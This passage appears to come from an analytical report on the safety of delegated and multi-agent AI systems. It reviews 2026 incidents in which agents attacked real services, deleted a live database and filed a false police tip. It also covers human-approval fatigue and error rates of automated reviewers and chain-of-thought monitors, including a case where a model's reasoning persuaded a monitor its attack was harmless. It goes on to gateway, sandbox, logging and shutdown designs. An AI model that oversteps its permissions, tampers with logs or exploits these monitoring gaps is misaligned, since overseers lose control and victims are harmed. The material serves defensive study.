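The agents largely did what their users wanted, so misalignment in the usual sense was not the main problem. The attackers themselves approved the most important steps. Human approval protects against an agent that departs from its user's wishes, but not against a user who means harm. Only safeguards under the developer's control, or the victims' own defences, could have stopped this campaign.

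### Failures that did and did not need a group

Two of these cases involved several agents, but in both, having several agents made less difference than it did at Hugging Face. In AISI's test, later agents benefited from what an earlier one had left behind, but one agent was responsible for the most serious sequence of actions. In the espionage campaign, delegation presumably let a few people attack more targets in less time, though one agent could probably have done much of the same work more slowly.

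The police tip, the PocketOS deletion and Anthropic's four evaluation cases each needed only one agent. These agents were unsafe alone, so the incidents don't support the premise that agents which are safe alone become unsafe together. They suggest that developers have yet to solve the simpler problem of making a single agent safe, and delegation would multiply that problem.

The Opus 4.7 case supports the premise that copies of a model fail in the same way. Four runs that could not communicate with each other all mistook the same real company for their target, and none stopped after recognising that it was real. If one of the four had been reviewing another's work, it might have approved the attack.

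### What case reports cannot show

The rate of these incidents depends almost entirely on which runs are counted. Anthropic's first review found six bad runs among 141,006, or one in 23,500. In August, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and sub-agents' logs. The seven bad runs then known amount to one in 69 million. In AISI's exercise, the rate was one in 12. A useful rate would cover only runs in which an agent had both a very hard task and an open connection, but nobody has published the number of those runs.

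Case reports also lack a comparison group. Human engineers delete live databases too, and Crane's account can't show whether agents do it more or less often per hour of work. The models in Anthropic's first three cases can't be reliably compared with each other either, because each model had a different task. Anthropic said in July that the cases were not a controlled comparison, but it still drew some optimism from them, which its later replays weakened.

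The number of reports is also a poor measure of how fast the problem is growing, because some of the apparent surge between July and October came from increased searching. Several of the 2026 cases came to light because OpenAI's disclosure prompted others to look. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI, too, went back through about 40,000 old transcripts after its own incident.

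To look for incidents that nobody had noticed, Anthropic had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first filter selected from the 481 million. Claude found the four known cases again and no others as serious. Finding all four is reassuring, because a search that catches only half of such cases would do so just 6% of the time. But it is little evidence that the search would catch cases that look different from those four. Claude may also make the same misjudgments as the agents it reviews. In a test described in the next section, Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded one of Anthropic's monitors that the model's attack was harmless.

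Claude Code keeps sub-agents' records for only 30 days by default, so many of Anthropic's customers could not search old transcripts as Anthropic could. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January case and 81 days to tell the police about the false tip. A company using the default limit that noticed a sub-agent's mistake that late would have no record of what the sub-agent had done.

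## Tests of human approval and automated checks

An attentive person reviewing every action could have stopped several of these incidents, including the false police tip and the PocketOS deletion. In a 2026 Anthropic study, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic reports that only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated action review, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

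### Approval fatigue and other reasons for misses

The testers showed signs of approval fatigue. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts.

Fatigue within a session explains only a small part of the result, though. If every tester had done as well as testers did early on, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143, and 874 would still have got through. Showing people fewer prompts may therefore help less than the fatigue explanation suggests. The decline could also have another cause, since Anthropic doesn't say whether it timed the dangerous prompt at random, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

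The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had nothing of their own to lose. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. A developer might look much harder at a command that could delete the company's database, so 13.6% is probably too low for careful people guarding their own systems. The study can't show how much better they would do. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

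Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code changes in real projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

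Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. But they didn't measure code quality, and reviewers may have commented less because the agents' code improved. Code review also differs from a permission prompt because a team can still fix finished code before using it.

Paying attention to an approval prompt doesn't help much if the prompt hides what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. For example, a short command to run a script looks routine, but something inside the script may cause the damage. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research for the same point, that displaying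 a request does not ensure that the user understands it.

### How automated action review works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the check that takes the person's place. Suppose an agent working directly for the owner of the small company tries to email the new prices to customers. Auto mode handles the request in these steps:

1. The harness looks for a rule that settles the matter, such as a narrow permission from the user. No such rule covers the email, so the request goes to the reviewing model.
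2. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but neither the tool results nor anything the agent has written to explain itself.
3. The model gives a one-word answer on whether to block, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is no, the email goes out.
4. If the answer is yes, the model looks at the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides.
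5. If it still decides to block, the agent receives the reason, along with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer because an agent could persuade it to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. When Anthropic included both the explanations and the tool results, the reviewer was worse at catching agents that went beyond what the user wanted. It missed the fewest when it saw only tool calls, but it then blocked actions that the user had plainly asked for.

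The reviewer doesn't see tool results, so if a user asks an agent to cancel a job and the agent names job 123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked that number up or invented it. The agent does read tool results, which may contain hidden instructions, so in auto mode a separate program scans them first and adds a warning to any that look suspicious.

When an orchestrator delegates a task, the sub-agent receives the orchestrator's message as if it came from the user. To a reviewer watching only the sub-agent, the task would look fully authorised even if the orchestrator had made it up. Auto mode therefore checks the task message before the sub-agent starts, while it can still compare the task with the user's own words. It checks again when the sub-agent finishes, reviewing everything the sub-agent did, because hidden instructions may have redirected the sub-agent partway through.

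Like a person, the reviewer can misjudge a command whose effects it can't see. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly what the user had asked for, but a deployment tool also overwrote source code in one and a database update also deleted three tables in the other. The paper proposes running each command in a sandbox first and giving the approving model a short report of what changed. In the database case, the report showed the file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough to justify blocking the update. The approving model took about three seconds per decision, no longer than without the report. Sandbox testing suits files and databases better than emails, whose effects happen outside any sandbox.

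### Misses and false alarms in Anthropic's tests

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it published error rates on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error measured | After the quick answer | After the full process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what staff wanted | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
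| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The written reasoning removes about 95% of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. In the job with 31 agents and 1,240 tool calls, the quick answer alone would wrongly block about 105 calls, and the full process about five. An agent can recover from five mistaken blocks, but 105 would make the product nearly unusable.

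The 17% figure is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Somebody had noticed each of the 52 actions, so they may also be easier to catch than average. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up" a proposed change, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite its history.

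Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Its later study suggests that such people are rare, though it didn't test people in the situations where they would be most careful.

Two outside organisations then tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate fell to 7%, but that figure includes the attacks Anthropic had seen. Among the attacks Anthropic had not seen, auto mode now caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had also missed 12% of these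 attacks at first, its miss rate on them would have fallen to about 8%.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, trying each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The success rate was 5.83% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its automated reviewer.

This result mostly reflects the models' own resistance to attacks. With all checks bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. OpenAI's reviewer made a much larger measured difference, since attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time without it. Ten tries at one scenario are also far from independent. With no successes in 72 scenarios, a tester can be 95% confident only that attacks would succeed in fewer than about 4% of similar scenarios.

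Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompting, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it and asked for more independent confirmation. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger claimed an 80% success rate for an attack on Claude Code in auto mode. A fixed set of attacks is easier to block than a person who keeps looking for one that works.

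### When users don't state the limits

Auto mode did far worse in an independent test of ambiguous requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but its limits were not. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The test's answer key counts deleting anyone else's files as out of scope.

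Auto mode let through 81.0% of the out-of-scope actions, including those it does not review. Of the 160 actions it did review, it let through 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Because it blocked about 30% of both kinds, its decisions on these requests were no better than chance.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's reviewer missed 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. Claude Code's result may not be a real improvement on April's 70.3%, because it comes from only 24 actions and changed when the test was rerun. The reviewer missed 13 of the 24 originally, then 10 in one rerun and 16 in the other.

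It's debatable whether these are the reviewers' errors. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that were not in the user's request or anything the agent had read. A human assistant might have missed those rules too, but a good one would probably have asked whose files to delete.

Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to the requests and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

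| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions missed: original request | Limits stated | Legitimate actions blocked: original request | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which making a reviewer stricter or more lenient can't achieve. The three agents also improved, proposing no out-of-scope actions when they redid all 128 tasks with the limits stated.

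Stronger reviewing models did not help in the same way. Codex and Qwen Code missed about as many actions when they used a more capable model from the same company. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to do the second, more careful check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With that model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another test, up from 23. Safeguards built on AI models may well improve as the models do, but a better model can still apply only the rules it has been given.

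Stating the limits is harder in practice than in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, who took complete and correct limits from the answer key. Delegation adds a further risk, because if the orchestrator leaves a limit out of the task message, it may not reach the sub-agent or a reviewer watching it. These errors now affect more people because, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode had become the default for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan by November.

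### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI's equivalent checks far fewer actions because it handles only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as reaching a blocked website or editing files outside the permitted folders.

The reviewer also receives more information. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that Codex sends it the planned action and recent context. According to Yang and colleagues, this context includes shortened tool results, and the reviewer can look up more information but can't change anything. It can therefore check who owns job 123, but it can also receive text hidden in a tool result.

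Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the same actions with and without tool results and the user's stated limits. Adding tool results made no overall difference when the limits were missing, but cut misses from 9% to 2% when they were stated. For commands that cancel jobs, which often identify the job only by a number, misses fell from 60% to 4%. Anthropic withholds tool results from the reviewer, which protects against injected text but makes this type of mistake harder to catch.

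Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that staff had approved. It denied 90.3% of synthetic actions that went beyond the user's wishes and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injection. The injection figure covers three kinds of attack and drops to 90.2% when deletion and tampering are included. OpenAI says the drop is mainly because the missed cases were not serious.

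Codex's reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. A low risk rating can outweigh missing permission. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs with the limits stated, the reviewer rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised and medium-risk, but approved 16 of them. Its explanations mostly mentioned that the action was small or reversible.

The table brings together the results for the two companies' reviewers.

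| Test | Reviewer | Harmful or out-of-scope actions missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by staff | Claude Code | not applicable | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond the user's wishes | Claude Code | 17% | not applicable |
| Synthetic data leaks | Claude Code | 5.7% | not applicable |
| Dangerous commands shown to testers | Claude Code | 11% | not applicable |
| Apollo's attacks, after repairs | Claude Code | 7% | not reported |
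| Ambiguous requests, April | Claude Code | 70% | 32% |
| Ambiguous requests, November | Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| Ambiguous requests, November | Codex | 93% | 10% |
| Real requests that staff had approved | Codex | not applicable | 0.9% |
| Synthetic actions beyond the user's wishes | Codex | 9.7% | not applicable |
| Synthetic prompt injections | Codex | 0.7% | not applicable |

Miss rates for automated review range from under 1% to 93%, so a single figure would mean little. Reviewers do well on actions that are dangerous in almost any setting, such as sending passwords to a stranger, but badly on actions that are wrong only because of something the user left unsaid. Even the two companies' results on the ambiguous requests aren't directly comparable, because each company tested its reviewer on its own agent's actions.

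OpenAI warns that its reviewer does not guarantee security, and the company's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer. It is also not designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could make a request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

### Monitors that read actions and reasoning

A reviewer judges one action just before it runs, while a monitor can read a longer record, either live or afterwards. Many monitors also read the agent's chain of thought. This extra context can reveal a harmful plan whose individual steps look ordinary. An agent that keeps its plan out of its written reasoning may still propose an action that a reviewer blocks, so Anthropic regards the two methods as complementary. Monitors that watch one agent at a time can miss harm spread across several agents.

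After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI extended its chain-of-thought monitors to its tests, and it now wants the monitors to cover every model connected to tools. The monitors look for signs of deception, cheating, data theft and sabotage, among other things. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false.

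A one-hour delay would have been short enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took nearly 13 hours to get from their first command on a server to administrator-level access, but far too long at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds. The live monitor that Anthropic built for its own tests is faster. It blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Replaying the 2026 incidents

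Both companies have tested whether their safeguards would have stopped the incidents of 2026. OpenAI compared agents using Codex's harness and instructions with agents using the simpler instructions it gives research models. In preliminary experiments, the Codex settings could cut attacks on systems outside the task to less than 1% of the original rate.

That is a large effect, but OpenAI doesn't give the original rate or the number of runs. If 1,000 agents would otherwise have attacked, up to ten still might, and at Hugging Face one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others. Instructions can also become less effective over a long run. Anthropic's reminders to Mythos 5 lost some of their effect within three turns.

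OpenAI also found that its automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Its current chain-of-thought monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That page would have helped only if staff acted on it, and OpenAI's staff had let the run continue after the alert in June.

Anthropic replayed three of its four incidents and found that auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the internal research model's. In a limited number of follow-up runs, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a block, but Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Anthropic thinks the rate for the research model may be low because its actions looked like a normal hacking exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow. Even at a 7% block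 rate, an agent would reach Claude Code's limit of 20 blocks after about 290 actions if the blocks were evenly spread, but it could do a lot of harm before then.

Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. In the research model's case, however, the monitor would have missed the incident without the reasoning, because it caught it only after the model noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, but this would produce more false alarms.

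Testing a monitor on known incidents overstates how well it works. Developers know what went wrong and can build the monitor to look for it. Anthropic's new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, but Anthropic designed them after those incidents. The test also leaves out incidents that were too subtle for anyone to notice. And a monitor can catch every bad run by flagging nearly everything. Anthropic's filters against hacking would have stopped all three incidents within the opening instructions, but they would also have stopped the legitimate exercise.

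Failures in these replays are therefore more informative than successes. Anthropic had not built its after-the-fact monitor around the Mythos 5 incident, and mistaken reasoning led the monitor to the wrong result.

### Adding a second check

Since every check misses something, developers combine them. Suppose one check misses 11% of harmful actions, as auto mode did with the testers' commands, and another misses 10%. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, the first lets 110 through. If the second check's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it misses 10% of those 110, so 11 get past both, or about 1%. But if the first check also misses every action the second misses, 100 get past both, or 10%, the same as with the second check alone.

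Real checks usually fall in between. When two checks miss shares *p* and *q* of harmful actions and their misses have correlation *r*, the share that gets past both is *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)). With the figures above, a correlation of 0.3 raises this share from 1.1% to about 3.9%.

In Anthropic's study of testers, using both people and auto mode would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. People blocked about 15% of the commands that auto mode also blocked, but only 5% of the 116 it missed, so the two tended to fail on the same commands.

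Checks that use different information may be less likely to fail in the same cases. Auto mode, which never reads the agent's reasoning, blocked most of Mythos 5's actions when the monitor that did read the reasoning accepted the model's excuse. The same monitor caught the research model, whose actions auto mode mostly allowed. Three incidents are far too few to estimate how often one check would make up for the other's failure.

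## Designs that limit and trace delegated authority

Reviewers and monitors sometimes misjudge what an agent is doing. Limits on access don't depend on their judgment, but they hold only as long as the software that enforces them works and the agent can't change it.

The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists ten principles for managing agents: least privilege, traceable identity, auditability, validated deployment, adversarial resilience, multi-agent stability, runtime assurance (checking that a running agent still behaves as it did in tests), interruptibility, legibility and human oversight. Practice is most developed for principles that come from ordinary computer security, such as least privilege, and much less mature for groups of agents.

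### Delegation that can only narrow authority

In Claude Code, a sub-agent inherits the orchestrator's permissions unless the user gives it a shorter list of tools. Muruaga proposes putting a gateway, which is software outside the model, between the agents and their tools. When a job starts, the gateway creates a signed record of what the agents may do, which they can't edit. It automatically issues a narrower version whenever one agent delegates to another.

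The record lists permitted resources (R), permitted types of action (A), permitted classes of data (D) and banned combinations of actions (X). A sub-agent gets only what both its parent's record (1) and its own role (2) allow, and it is subject to the bans in both:

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Suppose the small company's orchestrator can edit the price pages and read the customer list, while the web editor role allows edits to every page on the site but no access to customer data. The web sub-agent can then edit the price pages and nothing else.

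The record also contains six budgets, including limits on computing cost, irreversible effects and layers of delegation. Muruaga proves that under these rules a sub-agent can never reach more than its parent could. An attacker who takes over a sub-agent three layers down can therefore do only the damage that its permissions and remaining budgets allow. But the proof guarantees only that authority doesn't grow, so a parent could still pass on everything it has.

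### Splitting a $500 budget

The proof covers one line of delegation, from parent to child to grandchild, so it does not limit what sub-agents with the same parent can do together. Suppose the owner lets the orchestrator spend $500 on promoting the new prices. If two sub-agents each inherited the $500 limit, neither would have more authority than the orchestrator, but together they could spend $1,000.

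To prevent this, the gateway can subtract each grant from the parent's balance. The orchestrator gives $200 to an advertising sub-agent and $300 to a printing sub-agent, which leaves it with nothing. The gateway records who granted what to whom, then handles these requests in order:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising agent buys a $150 advertisement | Allowed | It has $50 left |
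| Advertising agent buys a $60 advertisement | Refused | It has only $50 |
| Printing agent starts a design agent with $350 | Refused | It has only $300 to give |
| Printing agent starts a design agent with $100 | Allowed | It keeps $200 |
| Design agent buys $90 of artwork | Allowed | It has $10 left |
| Printing agent orders $220 of leaflets | Refused | It has only $200 |
| Printing agent buys a $40 advertisement | Refused | It has the money but no permission to advertise |
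| Orchestrator spends $20 | Refused | It has given everything away |
| Advertising agent spends $30 on Saturday | Refused | Its authority expired on Friday |

The agents spend $240 in total, and no sequence of requests could take them past $500. This protection makes the system less useful, since the gateway refuses the $60 advertisement while $350 of the owner's money is still unspent. A shared budget would have allowed the purchase, but either sub-agent could then have spent all of it. The limit also doesn't ensure that the money is spent sensibly, and the gateway would approve $200 of useless advertisements.

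When agents work in parallel, two requests can arrive together. If a gateway checks both against the same balance, the agents can spend the same money twice. Muruaga's gateway avoids this by updating the budget before each action runs.

The owner may also change a limit partway through a task. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives the example of a purchasing agent that negotiates for several days with a $20,000 limit. The owner realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and agrees to a price above the new limit. The gateway therefore has to check the agent's current authority at every action.

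### Banning combinations of actions

Limiting each agent separately doesn't stop agents from combining their access, such as when one sub-agent can read the customer list and another can send email. Muruaga's gateway keeps a history of the whole job, so it can enforce rules such as "nobody emails outsiders after anyone has read confidential data".

The pricing job needs this combination. The owner can make an exception before the job starts, but then the rule no longer protects the list, and another control has to ensure that the email goes only to customers. Muruaga leaves checks on the details of a single permitted action to other tools.

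The bans also have to be complete. The gateway blocked all 544 simulated data thefts in a public set, but when Muruaga removed a single banned pair from the rules, 39.9% of the thefts succeeded.

### Laboratory results and their cost

Muruaga also tested what happens when an attacker fully controls the model. In 609 simulated cases, the test software inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the model's resistance made no difference. The last row of the table comes from a separate set of 510 cases in which one permitted action was enough to do the damage.

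| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money to an attacker | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Tampering, such as false calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Harm from a single permitted action | 100% | 60.4% |

Most of the attacks that still succeeded in the 609 cases looked like part of the user's task. For example, if the user has asked the agent to create calendar entries, the gateway can't easily distinguish a false entry from a real one.

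The gateway takes well under a millisecond per decision, and its main drawback is that it blocks some legitimate work. Across four kinds of office and personal tasks, agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about 84% of tasks without the gateway. With it, they completed 76% when a simulated person approved the actions held for approval, and about 70% when nobody was there to approve them. An operator would therefore lose between a tenth and a sixth of the finished tasks, a loss that is easier to justify for a bank than for a company that mostly does harmless work.

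These tests provide more evidence about tool use than about delegation. Muruaga tested the narrowing itself in 99 scripted chains of two to eight steps, and all 99 worked as designed. But Progent, a competing system that checks tool calls against written rules, also stopped every attack in a matched comparison and let agents complete about as many tasks. Much of the measured protection may come simply from having good rules outside the model.

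The attacks were also synthetic, and the inserted call didn't change after a refusal. An attacker who reads the data in one session and sends it in the next gets past the gateway, because the gateway's history covers only one session.

### Assigning, checking and taking back tasks

Permissions limit what a sub-agent may do but don't show whether it has done the job. Tomašev and colleagues propose ways to check this, which remain untested. Under what they call contract-first decomposition, an orchestrator delegates a task only if the result can be checked precisely. Otherwise it splits the task until each piece matches an available check, such as an automatic test. For example, there is no precise check for "Write a good email", but software can compare every price in the email with the price list, and a person can judge the tone.

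Before work starts, the orchestrator and sub-agent agree on the sub-agent's role, its resources, how often it reports and how the orchestrator will monitor it. The orchestrator can take the task back if the sub-agent exceeds its budget, fails a check or stops responding, or if a security system flags its actions. The next step depends on whether anyone can undo the failure. If a sub-agent fails at building a web page, another can automatically take over, but if an irreversible, high-stakes task fails, the orchestrator should end the work at once or refer it to a person.

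The overhead of this negotiating and checking can exceed the value of a small task, so Tomašev and colleagues would exempt short, predictable tasks with low stakes. They also warn that agents barely able to do a task could pass it back and forth, and suggest waiting periods before a task is reassigned.

Checking each piece separately can miss errors in the whole, because correct pieces can still combine into the wrong result, and more contracts won't fix this. The department therefore recommends a final check of the whole output against the user's original request. The checks also need protection from the agents, since a sub-agent that can delete a failing test can satisfy any contract that relies on that test.

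### Keeping agents apart

Giving each agent its own sandbox limits how far a failure can spread through the computers the agents use. The Singapore document cites Anthropic's argument that a sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network, because an agent with unrestricted access to one can get around limits on the other. It also describes a Tencent product that gives each agent its own operating-system kernel, so a failure in one sandbox can't spread to others on the same machine.

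Sandboxes don't stop a harmful message that one agent is allowed to send another. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on this problem. Agents can forward a bad message, summarise it and store it in shared memory, so one agent's failure can spread to the whole group. Jing and colleagues suggest that dividing up memory and privileges may be more durable than filtering prompts.

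Isolation limits information sharing, which is a large part of why groups of agents are useful. For example, the sub-agent that never received information about the wholesale price list was, in a sense, too isolated.

Structured messages are a compromise in which agents exchange forms with fixed fields instead of free text, much as tool calls already do. In the department's example, a company chatbot sends a booking agent a plain sentence requesting a flight to Sydney. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books business class from the wrong airport. If the request were instead a form with the departure airport left blank, the agent would ask for the airport before booking.

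A form helps only with the details its designer anticipated. If it has no field for customer type, the wholesale prices go missing again, and a free-text "notes" field brings back the original problem. A correctly completed form can also contain false information. For example, the AI Village agents could have entered their 93 imaginary contacts in valid fields.

The department suggests using placeholders for private data. The agents writing and sending the price email would work with labels such as "customer 17", and separate software would insert the real addresses just before sending, after checking that the data may go to that recipient. Because the agents would never see the addresses, they could not leak them, but they also could not notice if one was mistyped.

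### Identities and logs

When several agents use one account, a log may show that the account deleted a file but not which agent did it or for whom. Giving each agent its own identity addresses this and lets an operator revoke one agent's access without stopping the rest. Cloud providers already sell this service. Google Cloud, for example, ties each agent's credentials to the computing environment where the agent runs, so a stolen credential is useless elsewhere. Agents that exist for only a few minutes need temporary credentials, which makes the system harder to run.

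OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests, so a website can confirm that a request came from that agent. The signature does not show whether the user wanted the request.

A useful log links these identities, from the person who authorised a job to the agent that carried out each step. In Muruaga's version, each entry includes a code calculated from the previous one, which reveals any change to an old entry. Someone could still remove the newest entries unnoticed unless a separate copy exists. The gateway also refuses every action when it can't reach the log, so a logging fault stops all work.

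There is some evidence that logs outside the agents' control resist tampering. OpenAI reports that when agents in the ExploitGym tests tried to manipulate their record of tool use, none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read.

Logs can contain passwords and customers' data, so they attract attackers. They also can't always identify a culprit. The department notes that if the harm came from many reasonable actions by different agents, an investigator can attribute it only to the group.

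### Undoing work and stopping a whole tree

A saved state lets an operator return a system to a point before things went wrong. For a single agent, this can be as simple as restoring its files and memory, but Jing and colleagues explain that it is much harder with several agents because others may already have stored the faulty information. The Singapore document cites a proposal from Google Cloud to bundle an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse them as a unit. Neither method can recall a sent email, and a saved state is safe only if agents can't reach it. The recent backups at PocketOS lacked that protection.

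In the job with 31 agents, shutting down only the orchestrator could leave 30 sub-agents running with no agent coordinating them. The department recommends that each agent pass a stop signal to all the agents it started. In case the signal fails, it also recommends a time limit after which every agent shuts down and caps on how many agents can run. Claude Code and Codex already have such caps. The shutdown mechanism also has to be outside the agents so that they can't disable it.

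An abrupt stop can do damage too. If the web sub-agent has published half of the price pages when it is stopped, customers will see two sets of prices. The Singapore document therefore favours graduated responses, in which an operator first slows or pauses an agent, then isolates it, and shuts it down only if necessary. Time limits can end a long job that was going well.

Stopping one top-level agent and every agent below it would not have ended the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had launched the agents separately. To stop separately launched agents, an operator needs a way to find and halt every agent of a given type or on a given test.

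### One owner, several owners and the open internet

An owner that controls all the agents can apply all of these measures to every agent. When several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, each controls only its own agents and relies on the agreement for the rest. The table shows how developed each measure is and what changes when there are several owners.

| Measure | Status | With several owners |
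|---|---|---|
| Shorter tool lists for sub-agents | Deployed | Each owner limits its own agents, and the agreement can require limits from all |
| Automatic narrowing, budgets and banned combinations | Tested in a laboratory | A ban that spans owners needs a shared history |
| Contracts for assigning and taking back tasks | Proposed | The parties settle checks and penalties in advance |
| A sandbox for each agent | Deployed | Each owner isolates its own agents |
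| Structured messages and placeholders | Proposed | The agreement sets the format |
| Separate identities and credentials | Deployed | Owners need a common way to verify each other's agents |
| Tamper-evident logs | Partly deployed | Each owner signs its part of a joint log (proposed) |
| Undoing a group's actions | Proposed | Owners can cancel a deal only during an agreed waiting period |
| Caps on the number of sub-agents | Deployed | Each owner sets its own caps |
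| Stopping a whole tree | Proposed | Each owner stops its own agents, and whoever runs the shared environment can suspend the others |

An organisation that signs a log entry vouches for its account of what its agent did, but the signature doesn't prove that the account is true. Waiting periods give owners time to catch a bad deal, but they remove some of the speed that made agents attractive.

No authority can impose any of this on the open internet. The department's approach there starts from distrust, with an owner isolating its own agents and verifying every interaction. Signing an agent's requests helps a website recognise it, but only if the agent's developer chooses to sign them.

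A small company may not realise that it is dealing with an agent it can neither inspect nor stop. For example, it might build a customer-service agent expecting people to use it, and a customer might send a purchasing agent instead.

### Repairs after the 2026 incidents

Muruaga's guarantees apply only if an attacker can't take over the gateway, the log or the keys. That is a large assumption for the most capable models, because OpenAI's test agents had taken administrator control of a shared service. OpenAI now designs its research systems expecting that any single part may fail, according to its technical report of 26 August.

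By then, OpenAI required high-risk code written by models to run inside virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls. It also barred such work from reaching the internet, directly or through other services, except through a controlled service that supplied stored copies of web content. It was still working on other repairs, such as narrowing network access across its research computers and isolating or replacing shared services. It was also developing a tool to halt tests by agent, task or type of work, and a system to end tests automatically when staff didn't respond to an alert.

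An earlier repair shows why OpenAI wants several layers. Agents had built the first message board using a credential that many of them shared, without exploiting any flaw. When OpenAI rebuilt the package store, it removed this credential from new work, but agents had a new board within days.

Anthropic announced its own changes on 31 August. Besides the live monitor that blocks escape attempts, it had moved its riskiest hacking tests to stronger sandboxes and searched recent internal tests for escapes. No agent had broken out of Anthropic's own sandbox software. Agents had exploited several configuration mistakes, but none of these led to a break-in elsewhere.

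Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow new rules:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before each one.
- The model first tries to escape from the sandbox under close supervision, so that the tester can repair any weakness.
- The tester confirms that the task is possible.
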